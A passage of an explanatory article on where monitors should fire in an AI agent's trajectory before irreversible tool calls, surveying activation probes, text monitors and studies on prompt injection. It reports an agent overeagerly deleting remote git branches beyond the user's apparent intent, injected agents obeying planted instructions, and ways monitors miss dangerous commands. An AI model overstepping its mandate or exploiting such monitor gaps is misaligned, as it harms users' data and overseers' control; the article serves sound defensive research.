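# Where in an Agent's Trajectory Monitors Should Fire Before Irreversible Actions

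## How an agent's plan becomes an irreversible action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running a shell command, editing a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool results on one task.

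Most steps in an agent's trajectory do little damage if they go wrong, but a few can't be undone, such as a payment that settles or a deletion with no backup. Developers therefore run monitors alongside agents, which are programs that read part of the trajectory and raise an alarm when it looks dangerous. A monitor that waits for the finished command can check the command itself but leaves very little time to step in, while one that raises an alarm as the model is still deciding what to do leaves more time but has to rely on a prediction.

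Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system for the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are named lines of work in the version-control system git, and they can be stored on a developer's own machine (local) or on a shared server (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. There was no attacker, and a monitor looking for hostile reasoning would probably have found none.

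### One turn of the loop

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes an open harness for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Most agents work in roughly the same way. At the start of a turn, the harness converts the conversation so far (instructions, the user's request, earlier calls and their results) into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model then generates a reply one token at a time. gpt-oss writes its reasoning to an "analysis" channel, its tool calls to "commentary" and its answer for the user to "final". When the harness finds a call, it takes the tool's name from the message's recipient field, parses the arguments, runs the tool in a sandboxed container and appends the result to the conversation, which becomes the context for the next turn. A message on the final channel ends the task.

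Parsing a tool call can fail. Mavrin's harness treats an unknown tool, an unknown argument or unreadable JSON as an error the model can recover from, and it retries malformed calls up to ten times. In published logs of the larger gpt-oss-120b on a coding benchmark, the model called `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool, 860 times. The tool wasn't defined in the harness, so these calls never touched a file. Mavrin attributes the habit to training.

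### The token that closes the call

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows a complete tool call in harmony, the models' own format, after a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a line of reasoning on the analysis channel, saying that it needs to use a weather function. It then writes a message on the commentary channel. The message's header names the function as the recipient and labels the content as JSON, and its body contains one argument, the location. The message ends with a special token reserved for tool calls.

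That closing token is the commit token, which turns the call from unfinished text into something the harness can execute. OpenAI's example also contains a naming error. The instructions define a tool named `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`. A strict harness like Mavrin's would reject this as a call to an unknown tool, even though it includes the commit token.

The call token stops the model only if the serving software treats it as a stopping point. On the Hugging Face discussion page for gpt-oss-120b, a user reported that the default configuration left the call token off the list of tokens that end generation, so the model kept writing past its tool call.

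Other developers mark the end of a tool call differently. Meta's *Llama 3.1* describes a format in which an end-of-message token signals that the executing software needs to run a tool call, and Meta notes that the model itself executes nothing. But with developer-defined tools, the model emits that token only if the system prompt contains a particular line about its environment. Otherwise, the call ends with the ordinary end-of-turn token, and a monitor triggered only by the end-of-message token would miss it.

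Customers who use a model through an API may see no special tokens. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes a series of events that the client receives instead. The first opens a tool block with the tool's name and an empty input, the next ones carry fragments of the arguments, and another closes the block. A later event gives tool use as the reason the reply ended. For the client, the event that closes the block serves the same purpose as the commit token, because the complete input can then be parsed.

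Current Claude models stream arguments one complete key and value at a time, so a client sees nothing of a long argument until the model has finished it, and then receives it in a burst. Anthropic also offers "fine-grained" streaming, which skips the buffering and validation, so the text arrives sooner but may be partial or invalid JSON.

### Checkpoints and the point of no return

A checkpoint is a point in the trajectory where a monitor reads something and may raise an alarm. Three of them organise the research on this subject:

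- **Plan formation** is the stage before a tool call begins, when the model is settling what to do next. There may be reasoning to read, and sometimes a plan addressed to the user. In an example from OpenAI's harmony guide, the model announces that it will generate a web page, write a script and start a server, and only then makes its first call.
- **Argument generation** is the stage when the model writes the tool's inputs, such as a path, a recipient or a command.
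- **The commit token** closes the call, so a monitor can read the tool's name and every argument in full.

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can undo the action's effect on the world. It may come well after the commit token, because the harness still has to parse the call and may check permissions, and the request may then have to cross a network to the server that executes it. Some effects are themselves delayed, as when a bank accepts a payment order today and settles it tomorrow. A harness can also add a delay deliberately, by holding the call or staging its effect.

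The agent's next step also depends on the result that comes back, which can be misleading. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) examines the case where a request reaches the server and takes effect, but the response is lost on the way back. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if nothing had happened. Retrying might duplicate an irreversible action, while not retrying might leave the job undone. More reasoning cannot settle which is right, because the agent lacks the information. Wang injected faults of this kind into simulated tasks with three families of models. Tool interfaces designed around effects, for instance by making a repeated request harmless, cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Anyone who responds to an alarm faces the same ambiguity, because a timeout after an attempt to stop a call does not prove that the stop arrived in time.

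### What undoing an action takes

How much this matters depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes, borrowing from how database designers handle long transactions.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
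| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action makes the state acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction; cancelling a ticket for a fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | No repair exists, or its price is prohibitive | A settled financial transaction; deleting unique data without a backup | Full repair is impossible |

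Zhai and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that the costs follow directly from the definitions, but the result is still useful in practice. Once a compensable or irreversible action has run, a better model or planner cannot reduce the cost. Only different tools or a different order of work can, for example by putting the irreversible steps last.

An operation is normally called "idempotent" if running it twice has the same effect as running it once, and the paper's formal condition matches this meaning. Deleting a branch meets the condition because a second deletion removes nothing more, but the first deletion still changes the repository. The verbal definition in the table is therefore the one to use.

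A larger difficulty is that the class often depends on the situation, not the tool. Zhai and colleagues label each tool in their simulated benchmark with a class, which works for a tool that does one thing, but a shell can perform actions in all four classes. The class can vary even for a single command. The same command to delete a remote branch can be reversed with one command if a colleague still has a copy of the work, but if the server held the only copy, the work may be gone.

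### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

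These classifications are uncertain because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. They could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were safety tests. The calls also came from only one provider, over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026.

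Another problem is that the 0.8% figure counts individual calls, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible step could be far higher. Anthropic could not link calls into sessions, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long workflows such as repeated file edits. Mavrin notes that coding trajectories can easily exceed 100 steps. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, though they surely are not, more than half of tasks that long would include one.

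There is also no agreed definition of an irreversible action. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Under their stricter standard, the figure would presumably be lower. Anthropic's definition seems more useful for a monitor, since a correction does not make the customer forget the first email.

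### What monitors read, and how to score them

A text monitor reads what the agent visibly writes. It can be a fixed rule (such as flagging any command that contains a delete option), a trained classifier, or a second language model told what to look for. The text it receives may not include the agent's plan. For example, Anthropic lets developers receive either a summary of Claude's reasoning or no reasoning at all. Some designers withhold the reasoning from the monitor on purpose, as Anthropic does with the classifier that checks complete calls in Claude Code.

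An internal monitor reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. The monitor is usually an activation probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on examples labeled dangerous or harmless, records the activations at a chosen position and trains a small classifier on them. The simplest classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation compared with running the model, and it can produce a score at any token, even before the model has written any of its plan. Whoever runs the model can read its activations, but a customer using an API ordinarily gets only text and so can't use a probe.

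Researchers score both kinds of monitor the same way. Suppose a monitor rates eight tool calls. The three dangerous ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five harmless ones get 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

- **Recall** is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches. With the alarm set to sound above 0.65, it catches two of three, or 67%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Above 0.65 there are none, so the rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100%, but the monitor now flags two of the five harmless calls, a rate of 40%.
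- **AUROC** is the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 15 such pairs and the dangerous call wins 13 of them, so the AUROC is about 0.87.

Some developers, including Anthropic, instead report the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor misses. Recall is 100% minus this rate. None of these metrics measures when the monitor fires. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 may flag a deletion ten steps before it happens or a second after.

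### The branch deletion, checkpoint by checkpoint

Anthropic describes the request, the order of the agent's steps and why the deletion was blocked. It does not publish the agent's reasoning or exact commands, so the quoted reasoning, the commands and the number of branches below are illustrative.

| Moment | What a monitor can read | What it cannot yet tell |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The request; perhaps reasoning such as "find stale branches and remove them"; the activations, if the monitor has access | Whether the agent will delete anything, and whether it will touch the server |
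| The listing call | `git branch -r`, which only displays remote branches | Whether a deletion will follow |
| Argument generation | `git push origin`, then `--delete`, then branch names one after another | How many branches the command will cover |
| Commit token | The whole command, with 14 branch names | Whether copies exist elsewhere, and whether the user meant remote branches |

The agent's planning here spans more than one call. The listing changes nothing, and it would be a sensible step even for an agent that meant to show the user the list and ask. It does show that the agent is looking at the server rather than the user's own machine, which is a weak clue.

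During argument generation, a single word can be the only evidence that a command is destructive. Developers use `git push origin` every day to upload their work, and the command becomes a deletion only when `--delete` appears. A monitor inside the serving system could catch that word as the model writes it. But a shell tool typically takes the entire command as one argument, and Anthropic's default streaming sends the client nothing of an argument until the model has finished it, so a monitor in the client would see `--delete` at nearly the same moment as the commit token.

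The complete command shows exactly what the agent is going to do, but not whether the agent is wrong to do it. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the call are that the request was vague, that the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only local branches. Neither the text nor the activations can settle which branches the user meant, so somebody would have to ask the user.

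## Monitoring while the plan forms

The agent in the branch-deletion case had a vague request, a list of remote branches and probably some idea of what to do with them before it wrote `git push`. How well a monitor can predict the command from these depends partly on what the monitor reads, and at least as much on which cases its developers trained it to distinguish.

### What a monitor can read before the call

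The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence, if the monitor has access to it. The agent may also state a plan, which, unlike a single call, shows the order of the steps. Order matters because backing up a branch before deleting it is safe, but deleting it first leaves nothing to back up. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a detector for embodied agents, which control robots or simulated bodies. The detector checks the complete plan before the agent starts, and it caught dangers in the order of actions that step-by-step checks missed.

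Probes often read the activations at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed everything in its context, but relying on a single token is fragile. In *Latent Undertow*, about three ordinary typos per message cut the recall of a probe for malicious instructions by 12 percentage points, at a threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless cases. Combining several token positions almost eliminated the loss from a typo in one place, but typos spread through the message still reduced recall by about 3.8 points. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) averages the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action to steady the signal.

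### Training a probe to forecast an action

Researchers train a probe to forecast an action by pairing activations from one moment in a run with a label from a later one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used this method to find out when a reasoning model decides whether to call a tool. They ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests that sometimes need a tool and sometimes don't, and labelled each run by what the model eventually did. They collected activations from nine positions in each run, starting just before the first word of reasoning, and trained a separate probe for each position and layer.

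Before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early verdict matched the final one more than 80% of the time. The models therefore usually leaned towards their final choice before writing anything, but a substantial minority of early verdicts changed by the end.

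Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether this signal influences the decision. They computed the difference between the average activations in tool and no-tool runs, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the difference was added or subtracted. In one run, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, but the altered one reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A monitor reading that reasoning would have seen a justification for the call, but no sign that the altered activations had caused it.

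In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, before a model generated anything, probes could detect whether the task needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. A probe that separates attacked runs from ordinary ones could therefore score well just by detecting an upcoming tool call, which is not in itself dangerous.

### Predicting an unsafe answer from unfinished reasoning

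In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared written reasoning with activations as a source of early warning. Their models had no tools. The researchers gave them harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and tried to predict whether the final answer would comply or refuse. To label unfinished reasoning, they cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, made the model answer from that point and had an automated judge rate the answer. A probe read the activations at the end of each sentence.

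On one benchmark, the activation probe scored 69 out of 100 on F1, which here measures how well a monitor finds safe answers without mislabelling unsafe ones. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning as text, scored 52, and a classifier that looked for harmful content did no better. Human readers also did worse than the probe. Reasoning could sound harmful and still end in a refusal, or acknowledge that a request was illegal and still end in instructions. But on a Llama-based model, a text classifier beat the probe by 61 to 54 on a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

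The probe's F1 for predicting harmful answers rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judged that reliable prediction takes about half the reasoning. Every request in the data was harmful, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising a harmful request. Developers of monitors for agents often train and test on a mixture of attacked and ordinary runs, which allows that shortcut.

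### Exposure and behavioural commitment

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. Exposure means the agent has read the instruction. Behavioural commitment, which is unrelated to the commit token, means the agent goes on to produce the unsafe action. *StepGuard* (2026) makes the same distinction in its formal definitions, where a context can contain a source of risk and still be safe if the agent handles it correctly.

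*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows how a monitor can learn to detect exposure while appearing to predict commitment. The experiment uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data that tools return. Sinha combined 40 office tasks with six attacker goals to make 240 attacked cases, and added 40 clean ones. In one attacked case, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and text in the calendar tells the agent to delete a file. Qwen2.5-7B generated the next tool call in each case, and in 141 of the 240 attacked cases it called a tool that served the attacker.

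Sinha trained a simple probe in the obvious way, by comparing the 141 unsafe cases with everything else. The probe measures whether a case's activations are closer to the average unsafe case or to the average of the rest. It mostly learned to detect the attack. It separated the attacked-but-safe cases from the clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), although both groups had the same label in training. When it had to pick out the unsafe cases among the attacked ones, using only activations from before the action, its AUROC was only 0.672.

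Sinha then removed the clean cases and trained on the 141 unsafe cases against the 99 attacked-but-safe ones. Both groups had been attacked, so the probe could no longer separate them by detecting an attack. The same kind of probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe, which learns a weight for each activation, reached 0.853. The total gain therefore reflects a better classifier as well as better training data. A simple text baseline, which used only weighted counts of words and word pairs in the agent's visible context, reached 0.855.

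These scores come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the cases and tests on the rest. Each user task appears in six attacked cases, so the same task can appear in both training and testing, and a probe may score higher because it recognises the task. When Sinha kept all cases from each task together (grouped folds), the logistic probe fell to 0.795, the text baseline to 0.780 and the simpler probe to 0.747. The forecast holds up under this stricter test, but activations still have no clear advantage over text.

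Sinha repeated the experiment on two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with 480 attacked cases each. The table gives AUROCs, with grouped-fold scores in parentheses.

| Model | Unsafe v. all others: detecting exposure | Unsafe v. all others: forecasting the unsafe call | Exposed cases only: logistic probe | Exposed cases only: text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
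| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

Training on exposed cases gave a useful forecast for all three models, but training on the mixed set produced a different kind of monitor for each model. On Mistral, the probe ranked attacked-but-safe cases as less dangerous than clean ones. Sinha notes that 313 of the 353 cases in Mistral's "all others" group were attacked but safe, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo's group had almost the same make-up (279 of 319) and its probe detected exposure well. A developer therefore has to test both how well a probe forecasts unsafe actions and how well it detects exposure.

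### What an early alarm detects

On Qwen, the probe from the mixed training set raised an early alarm before all 141 unsafe calls. But it also raised one in all 99 cases where the agent was attacked but acted safely, and in 18 of the 40 clean cases, so only 55% of its alarms came before an unsafe call. A developer who compared only attacked and clean runs would not count the 99 as false alarms, and would conclude that the alarm could fire as soon as the agent reads the planted text. Knowing that an agent has read an attacker's instruction is useful and may justify a closer check of the next few calls, but it does not show that the agent has decided to obey.

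Retraining reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. To catch 90% of the unsafe cases, the logistic probe had to flag 34% of the cases that were attacked but safe, and the text baseline had to flag 39%. Sinha did not measure how often either would flag clean traffic. The logistic probe also transferred badly to attacks with four unfamiliar wordings, scoring 0.572, close to chance, while the simpler probe scored 0.756 and the text baseline 0.794.

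Sinha also tried asking Qwen directly. It detected attacks in its context with an AUROC of 0.985, but predicted its own compliance at only 0.615. A larger model might do better as a judge. A separate system that translates activations into readable text scored even lower, at 0.570, and its explanations included details that weren't in the task, such as a savings balance.

Each trajectory in the experiment had three steps, with the unsafe call at the third, so a monitor could predict it at most two steps ahead. The logistic probe did about as well two steps ahead (0.878) as one step ahead (0.871). But Qwen generated only one action per case, and the earlier steps were points just before that action, such as the moment after the agent read the planted text, rather than separate rounds of tool use. A deployed agent may make dozens of calls between reading an instruction and acting on it, and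 Sinha's experiment didn't test whether a probe could forecast that far ahead.

The same problem would arise with the branch deletion, even though it had no attacker. The equivalent of exposure is a vague clean-up request to an agent with access to remote branches. A probe trained to tell such runs from ordinary coding work would probably learn to recognise vague clean-up requests. To forecast the deletion, it would also need training runs where the agent received an equally vague request and stopped to ask.

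### Tracking the context as it arrives

Some attacks can't be detected from any single message. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces DART, a monitor that follows the whole run. Each time the agent receives a user message or a tool result, DART records the activations at the last token and subtracts the previous recording. It then scores how far this change points in the direction that distinguishes harmful training runs from benign ones. DART adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set so that about 10% of benign calibration runs would cross it. It does this before the agent writes its next call.

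Each change starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel. If *h* is the activations and *u* is the harmful direction, the total is (*h* now − *h* at the start) · *u*. The running total is therefore a linear probe on the current activations, measured from a fixed starting point. Splitting the total into steps lets DART identify which message or tool result contributed most.

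Ordinary tool use also moves the activations, and these small shifts add up. On ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise ordinary runs, DART's AUROC with the uncorrected direction was only 0.57 to 0.71 across six models. In every harmful run on the largest model, the total peaked before the attack arrived. The researchers then removed the average benign change and its main patterns of variation from the direction. Those patterns mostly reflected how far the conversation had gone and whether the text came from a user or a tool. The AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 0.98, and DART caught 60% to 85% of attacks with no false alarms.

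DART did better on MT-AgentRisk, where attackers split a harmful task into turns that look harmless individually. It flagged every attack, but also an average of 12% of benign runs. After flagging a run, DART adds a reminder to the agent's context, quoting the suspect text. This cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. But in a data-theft test, the reminder raised the attack success rate on one small model from 33% to 87%, apparently because the model followed the quoted instruction.

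DART is best understood as a detector of dangerous context. Its training and main tests compare harmful runs with benign ones, with no separate group for runs in which the agent met an attack and resisted it. There were hardly any such runs on ASEval, where undefended agents refused only 3% of the time. On five of the six models, the largest single score fell on planted text about 80% of the time, as would be expected if DART detects exposure to an attack. Wang and colleagues leave open whether DART would fire when an agent reads an attack and ignores it.

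### Forecasting failure

*Goal-Drift Probes* looks further ahead but predicts a different outcome, which is whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will fail because it loses track of its goal. The agent carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Three steps before the failure, the probes had an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 without information about the step number, which might otherwise have revealed the outcome. It was lower on newly collected runs, at 0.88 to 0.91.

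*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal even earlier in simulated crafting and shopping tasks. Its probes could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction. Monitors that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour were barely better than chance in that round and became informative around the third or fourth. The probes' signal was weak in ALFWorld, which the paper treats as a stress test. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.989 above, though part of the gap may arise because predicting failure from the first round is harder than predicting it three steps ahead.

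Neither monitor predicts harm. An agent that forgets its task usually wastes time and computing power. A failure probe would probably not fire on an agent that deletes the wrong branches, because that agent may be completing its task exactly as it understood it. These results do show that activations can carry information about a run's outcome several steps in advance.

### Forecasting a defined unsafe state

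A monitor can also predict harm from how past runs unfolded, without reading the model's activations or plan. In *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026), an expert defines the unsafe state, such as a stove left on while a household robot is out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. The expert also chooses a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the stove is on. ProbGuard records how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another, and uses these frequencies to estimate the chance that the current run will reach the unsafe state. It raises an alarm if that chance exceeds a threshold.

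As a simplified example, suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step there is a 60% chance that it returns and switches the stove off, a 10% chance that it passes the time limit and a 30% chance that nothing changes. The chance that it eventually passes the limit is 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%, so its chance of staying safe is about 86%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would raise an alarm.

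The choice of threshold has a large effect on both lead time and false alarms. In simulated driving, where the monitored system was not a language model, ProbGuard with a 30% threshold gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with no false alarms. At 70%, the longest lead time rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario. At 50%, it flagged three-quarters of them.

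Wang and Wei also tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on household tasks. With a 90% threshold and a warning added to the agent's prompt, unsafe outcomes fell from 40.6% to 14.1%, while task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead of warning it cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6% but reduced task completion to 10.4%.

Of the monitors here that watch acting agents, ProbGuard has the clearest claim to predict harm, because its target is a defined unsafe state, but this also limits it to dangers that an expert has anticipated. It assumes that the facts chosen to describe a situation include everything relevant to what happens next, so it would treat two agents in the same situation identically even if only one intended to delete something. For the branch deletion, the facts would have to include whether a copy exists and whether the user had approved deleting remote branches.

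### Whether to fire this early

If a monitor raises an alarm while the plan is forming, the agent hasn't started writing the dangerous call, so there is nothing to intercept or reverse and the agent can simply change the plan. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes systems that send the detected problem back to the planner, which then looks for a safe way to do the same task. An early alarm can also lead the agent to reorder the work, for example by making a backup before a deletion. A monitor that checks only the deletion can block it, but by then the agent may have completed half of a plan that no longer makes sense.

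But agents do not always do what they planned. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 trajectories of coding agents and found that agents sometimes departed even from plans given in their instructions, though periodic reminders helped. Checking the plan therefore can't replace checking the call. Many worrying plans are also never carried out, because the agent reconsiders or the user rejects the plan. In Sinha's experiment, 99 of the 240 attacked cases ended without the unsafe call, even with a small model and attacks that often worked.

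Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. If the two checks stop different runs, only 96% of successful runs pass both. An agent makes or revises a plan at nearly every turn, so a monitor at this stage has many chances to raise a false alarm over a long task.

Waiting also gives the monitor better evidence. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared a probe at the last token before the tool call with the model's uncertainty as it wrote the call. They tested three models under four AgentDojo conditions and counted a call as wrong if it did not match the benchmark's reference. The uncertainty score had the higher AUROC in all 12 combinations, but the difference was statistically significant in only one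 (0.758 versus 0.431). They trained the probe only on runs without attacks, and a wrong call is not necessarily a harmful one, so the result does not rule out a better early probe. But the uncertainty score has the advantage of using the call's own tokens, which do not exist yet when an early probe runs.

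## Monitoring while tool arguments are written

Once the model starts writing a tool call, a monitor can read part of the action instead of relying entirely on a forecast. A path or branch name identifies the target, a recipient shows who will get the data, and a flag can change what the whole command does. The order in which these appear largely determines how much warning the monitor gets.

### The branch deletion, token by token

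The table follows the illustrative command from the branch-deletion case, assuming 14 branch names of about five tokens each and three tokens to finish the call (a quotation mark, a closing brace and the commit token).

| Text so far | What has become clear | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| `git push` | The agent will change something on a server | 76 |
| `git push origin` | Which server | 75 |
| `git push origin --delete` | The change is a deletion | 73 |
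| The same, plus one branch name | The first branch to go | 68 |
| The same, plus all 14 names | The full list, unless the model adds another name | 3 |
| The commit token | The whole command | 0 |

The command is ambiguous until `--delete`, which appears with more than 90% of the call still to be written. So much remains only because the command lists many branches. A command to delete one branch would have about eight tokens left. Git also accepts the flag at the end, as in `git push origin old-login --delete`, which leaves three tokens. A rule that searches for `--delete` would miss `git push origin :old-login`, which marks the deletion with a colon instead.

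Other tools vary in the same way. If an email tool takes the recipient first and the body last, a monitor can check the address while the model writes hundreds more tokens. If a payment tool takes the amount last, the monitor can't check it until just before the call closes.

### From token scores to an alarm

A monitor at this checkpoint works best inside the software that runs the model, because a client may not receive an argument until the model has finished it. After each token, the monitor computes a score from the activations or the text so far and combines it with the earlier scores, a step called pooling. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the monitor signals the software to stop generating.

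*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual pooling rules. Suppose that each word is one token, the threshold is 0.7, and a monitor scores `git` at 0.1, `push` at 0.2, `origin` at 0.2, `--delete` at 0.9 and the first branch name at 0.6. The maximum rule fires at `--delete`. The mean of all the scores doesn't fire, because the harmless opening words keep it at 0.35 at `--delete` and 0.40 at the branch name. A rolling mean over two words reaches 0.55 at `--delete` and fires at the branch name, where it reaches 0.75. The last-token rule uses only the newest score. If the monitor applies it once, after the branch name, it doesn't fire, because that score is 0.6. If the monitor applies it after every token, it is equivalent to the maximum rule, since both fire the first time any score crosses the threshold.

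Smoothing makes a monitor less sensitive to a single odd token, but it delays the alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a moving average in which the newest score counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, this average takes seven tokens to pass 0.5. In the one-branch deletion, that would leave two tokens before the call closed. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes another rule, which stops generation only after a set number of tokens have been flagged. Both methods come from text moderation, where a reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and a short command can end before either one triggers.

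The choice of pooling method seems to matter little when a monitor checks finished calls. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of combining a small model's activations to detect wrong calls, and accuracy ranged only from 73.9% to 74.6%. The choice matters more while a call is still being written, because it determines when the monitor raises an alarm.

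The uncertainty score that Bhandari and Lingthep compared with an early probe is also a pooled token score. It measures how widely the model spread its probability among possible next tokens, averaged over the tokens of the call. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC for detecting wrong calls was 0.78 to 0.82 across the four test conditions, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for the probe. But the average covered the whole call, so the experiment doesn't show how early a running average would become useful.

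### False alarms from unfinished commands

An unfinished command can look much worse than the complete one. The database command `DELETE FROM orders` would empty a table, but adding `WHERE id = 7` limits it to a single order. The command `git push origin --delete old-login --dry-run` deletes nothing, because the last flag makes git only show what it would do. A monitor that fires at the first alarming word would flag both commands.

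Training data can make the problem worse. Labels usually cover a whole chat reply and don't show where the harm begins. *ADTGuard* (2026), a safeguard that checks each token of a reply before releasing it, addresses this gap. If a developer labeled every token of a dangerous command as unsafe, a classifier could learn to treat `git push` as suspicious. Token-level labels don't necessarily solve this. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 chat replies. Two monitors trained on token-level labels often fired near the start of a reply, before anything unsafe had appeared.

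One remedy is to wait until the model finishes an argument before scoring it. This works well for a tool with separate fields for the recipient, subject and body. It helps much less with a shell command, which is usually a single argument.

### Halting a half-written call

The serving software can stop a model after any token by not generating the next one. If it stops the model before the commit token, the harness has no complete call to run, so it can discard the fragment and the branches remain unchanged.

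Monitoring a call while its arguments are being written is safe only if the harness waits for the full call before running it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists design rules that Joshi wrote after building one harness and testing ten others. One rule allows only read-only calls to start before the reply ends. The paper also lists failures to test for, including a harness running a half-written call from an interrupted reply. Joshi's own harness had a related bug, in which it stored a reply as complete when the stream had closed without a stated reason.

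If a monitor stops a model partway through writing a command, the fragment can do more damage than the full command. Suppose the model is writing `rm -rf /home/ana/project/tmp`, which deletes a temporary folder, and the monitor halts it after `/home/ana`. If the harness adds the missing quotation mark and brace and runs the result, it will delete Ana's entire home folder.

Some agent systems also save time by predicting the next call and sending it while the model is still reasoning. In the worked example in *ETA* (2026), such a system sent a request for an order number that did not exist. On another turn, it predicted five times that the agent would transfer the customer to a human, but the agent only wrote a message. Halting generation cannot recall a request that has already been sent, so predicted calls need to be harmless, such as lookups.

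The measured results on halting come from chat, not tool calls. *SentGuard* (2026) checks replies sentence by sentence and saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the benchmark, by stopping unsafe ones early. The whole branch-deletion call is only about 80 tokens long and contains no sentences. No published experiment appears to have halted tool calls partway through their arguments and measured how many harmful actions this prevented or how many harmless calls it interrupted.

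Checking partial output is also less useful for tool calls than for chat. A chat user may read each word as it appears, but a partial tool call normally has no effect. If the harness can hold the finished call for a check, a monitor loses little by waiting for the commit token, and it can then check the complete command. An earlier alarm is mainly useful when the harness cannot hold the call, or when the alarm lets a slower check start sooner.

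### The right tool with the wrong argument

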